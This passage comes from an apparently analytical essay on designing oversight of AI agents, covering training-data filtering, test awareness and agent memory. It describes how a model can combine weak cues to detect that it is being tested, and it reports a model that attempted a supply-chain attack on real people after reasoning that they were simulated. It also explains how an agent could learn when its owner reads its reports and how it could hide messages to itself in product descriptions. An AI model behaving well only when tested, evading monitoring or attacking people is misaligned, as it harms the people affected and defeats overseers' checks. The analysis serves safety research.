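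Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than filtering out discussion of misaligned AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then decides against it, so they teach the model about misbehaviour instead of hiding it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models trained only on safe data can still combine and generalize what they have learned into unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the training text.

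Removing every text about misaligned AI would also make a model less useful for studying misalignment, so, as with STEM AI, the restriction would mainly hurt safety research. Adding examples of good AI behavior instead avoids this loss, though a developer might still want to filter out the most harmful texts.

### Knowing that a test is a test

Real language models often notice signs that they are in a test, which gives them information similar to what the sensor that reveals graded cases provides. A model that behaves well only when it notices these signs will look safer than it is.

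A developer can try to remove these signs, but a capable model can combine many weak ones. Suppose a model initially assigns a 10% probability to being in a test. If it then detects ten independent details, such as an oddly tidy inbox, that are each twice as likely in a test as in real use, that probability should rise to 99%. If the developer removes five of these details, the probability should still rise to 78%.

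According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The UK AI Security Institute described its testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This result shows that hiding the possibility of a test from such a model is nearly hopeless, but the model may still be unable to tell tests from real work. If it also raised the question in 96% of real jobs, its suspicion wouldn't help it identify tests, and the designer would have no reason to fear that suspicion.

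The more important question is whether suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic examined this by inspecting models' internal activity during automated audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large these changes were or whether they made the behaviour look better or worse. In the medical example, this is like knowing that the AI recognizes graded cases without knowing whether it is right 72% or 90% of the time overall.

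Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested would remove the need to hide tests from it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, includes this goal. This approach would not reduce performance, but it requires the good behaviour that the tests are supposed to check.

Confusion about tests can also make a model more dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated parts of the test.

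Making tests indistinguishable from real use has a drawback, because real use then also looks like a test. This does no harm if an agent, like the medical AI, is more careful when it suspects a test. But an agent that would attack simulated people needs to be able to tell when people are real. Better information might not have been enough for Mythos 5, however. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

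Developers could also remove texts about testing from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions filtering out information about honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave) and about the monitoring of a model's reasoning. The paper says its results should extend to such material but doesn't test this. Filtering might prevent a model from learning how standard tests work, but the model could still notice signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy inbox.

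### Memory between sessions

An agent that starts every session with a blank memory can't continue a plan from the day before unless it leaves itself some kind of message. It also can't work out over time when people are watching. If the mug shop's owner reads the agent's reports only on Fridays, an agent with memory may notice this after a few weeks. An agent can therefore use memory to learn what the designer was trying to hide about grading.

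The loss depends on how much the agent would have learned on the job. Suppose one of the shop's suppliers delivers 90% of orders on time and another delivers 60%, but nobody knows which is which. An agent that forgets every order has to choose at random, and 75% of its deliveries arrive on time. With memory, it would soon learn which supplier to use and get close to 90%. For a translation service that handles unrelated documents, the loss might be almost zero.

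The owner can recover much of this by keeping a short record herself, with a line for each supplier's late deliveries. In Blackwell's terms, the record carries less information than a full memory, but it has enough for this decision. She can also read every line, which she couldn't do with thousands of pages of the agent's notes. However, keeping the record takes her time, and she may leave out something she didn't know was important.

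Even if the agent's notes are deleted, it could leave itself a message in a product description or the text of an order and read it the next morning. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict what the agent can write as well as what it can remember. Being unable to edit product descriptions or place orders would limit a shop agent much more than losing its memory alone.
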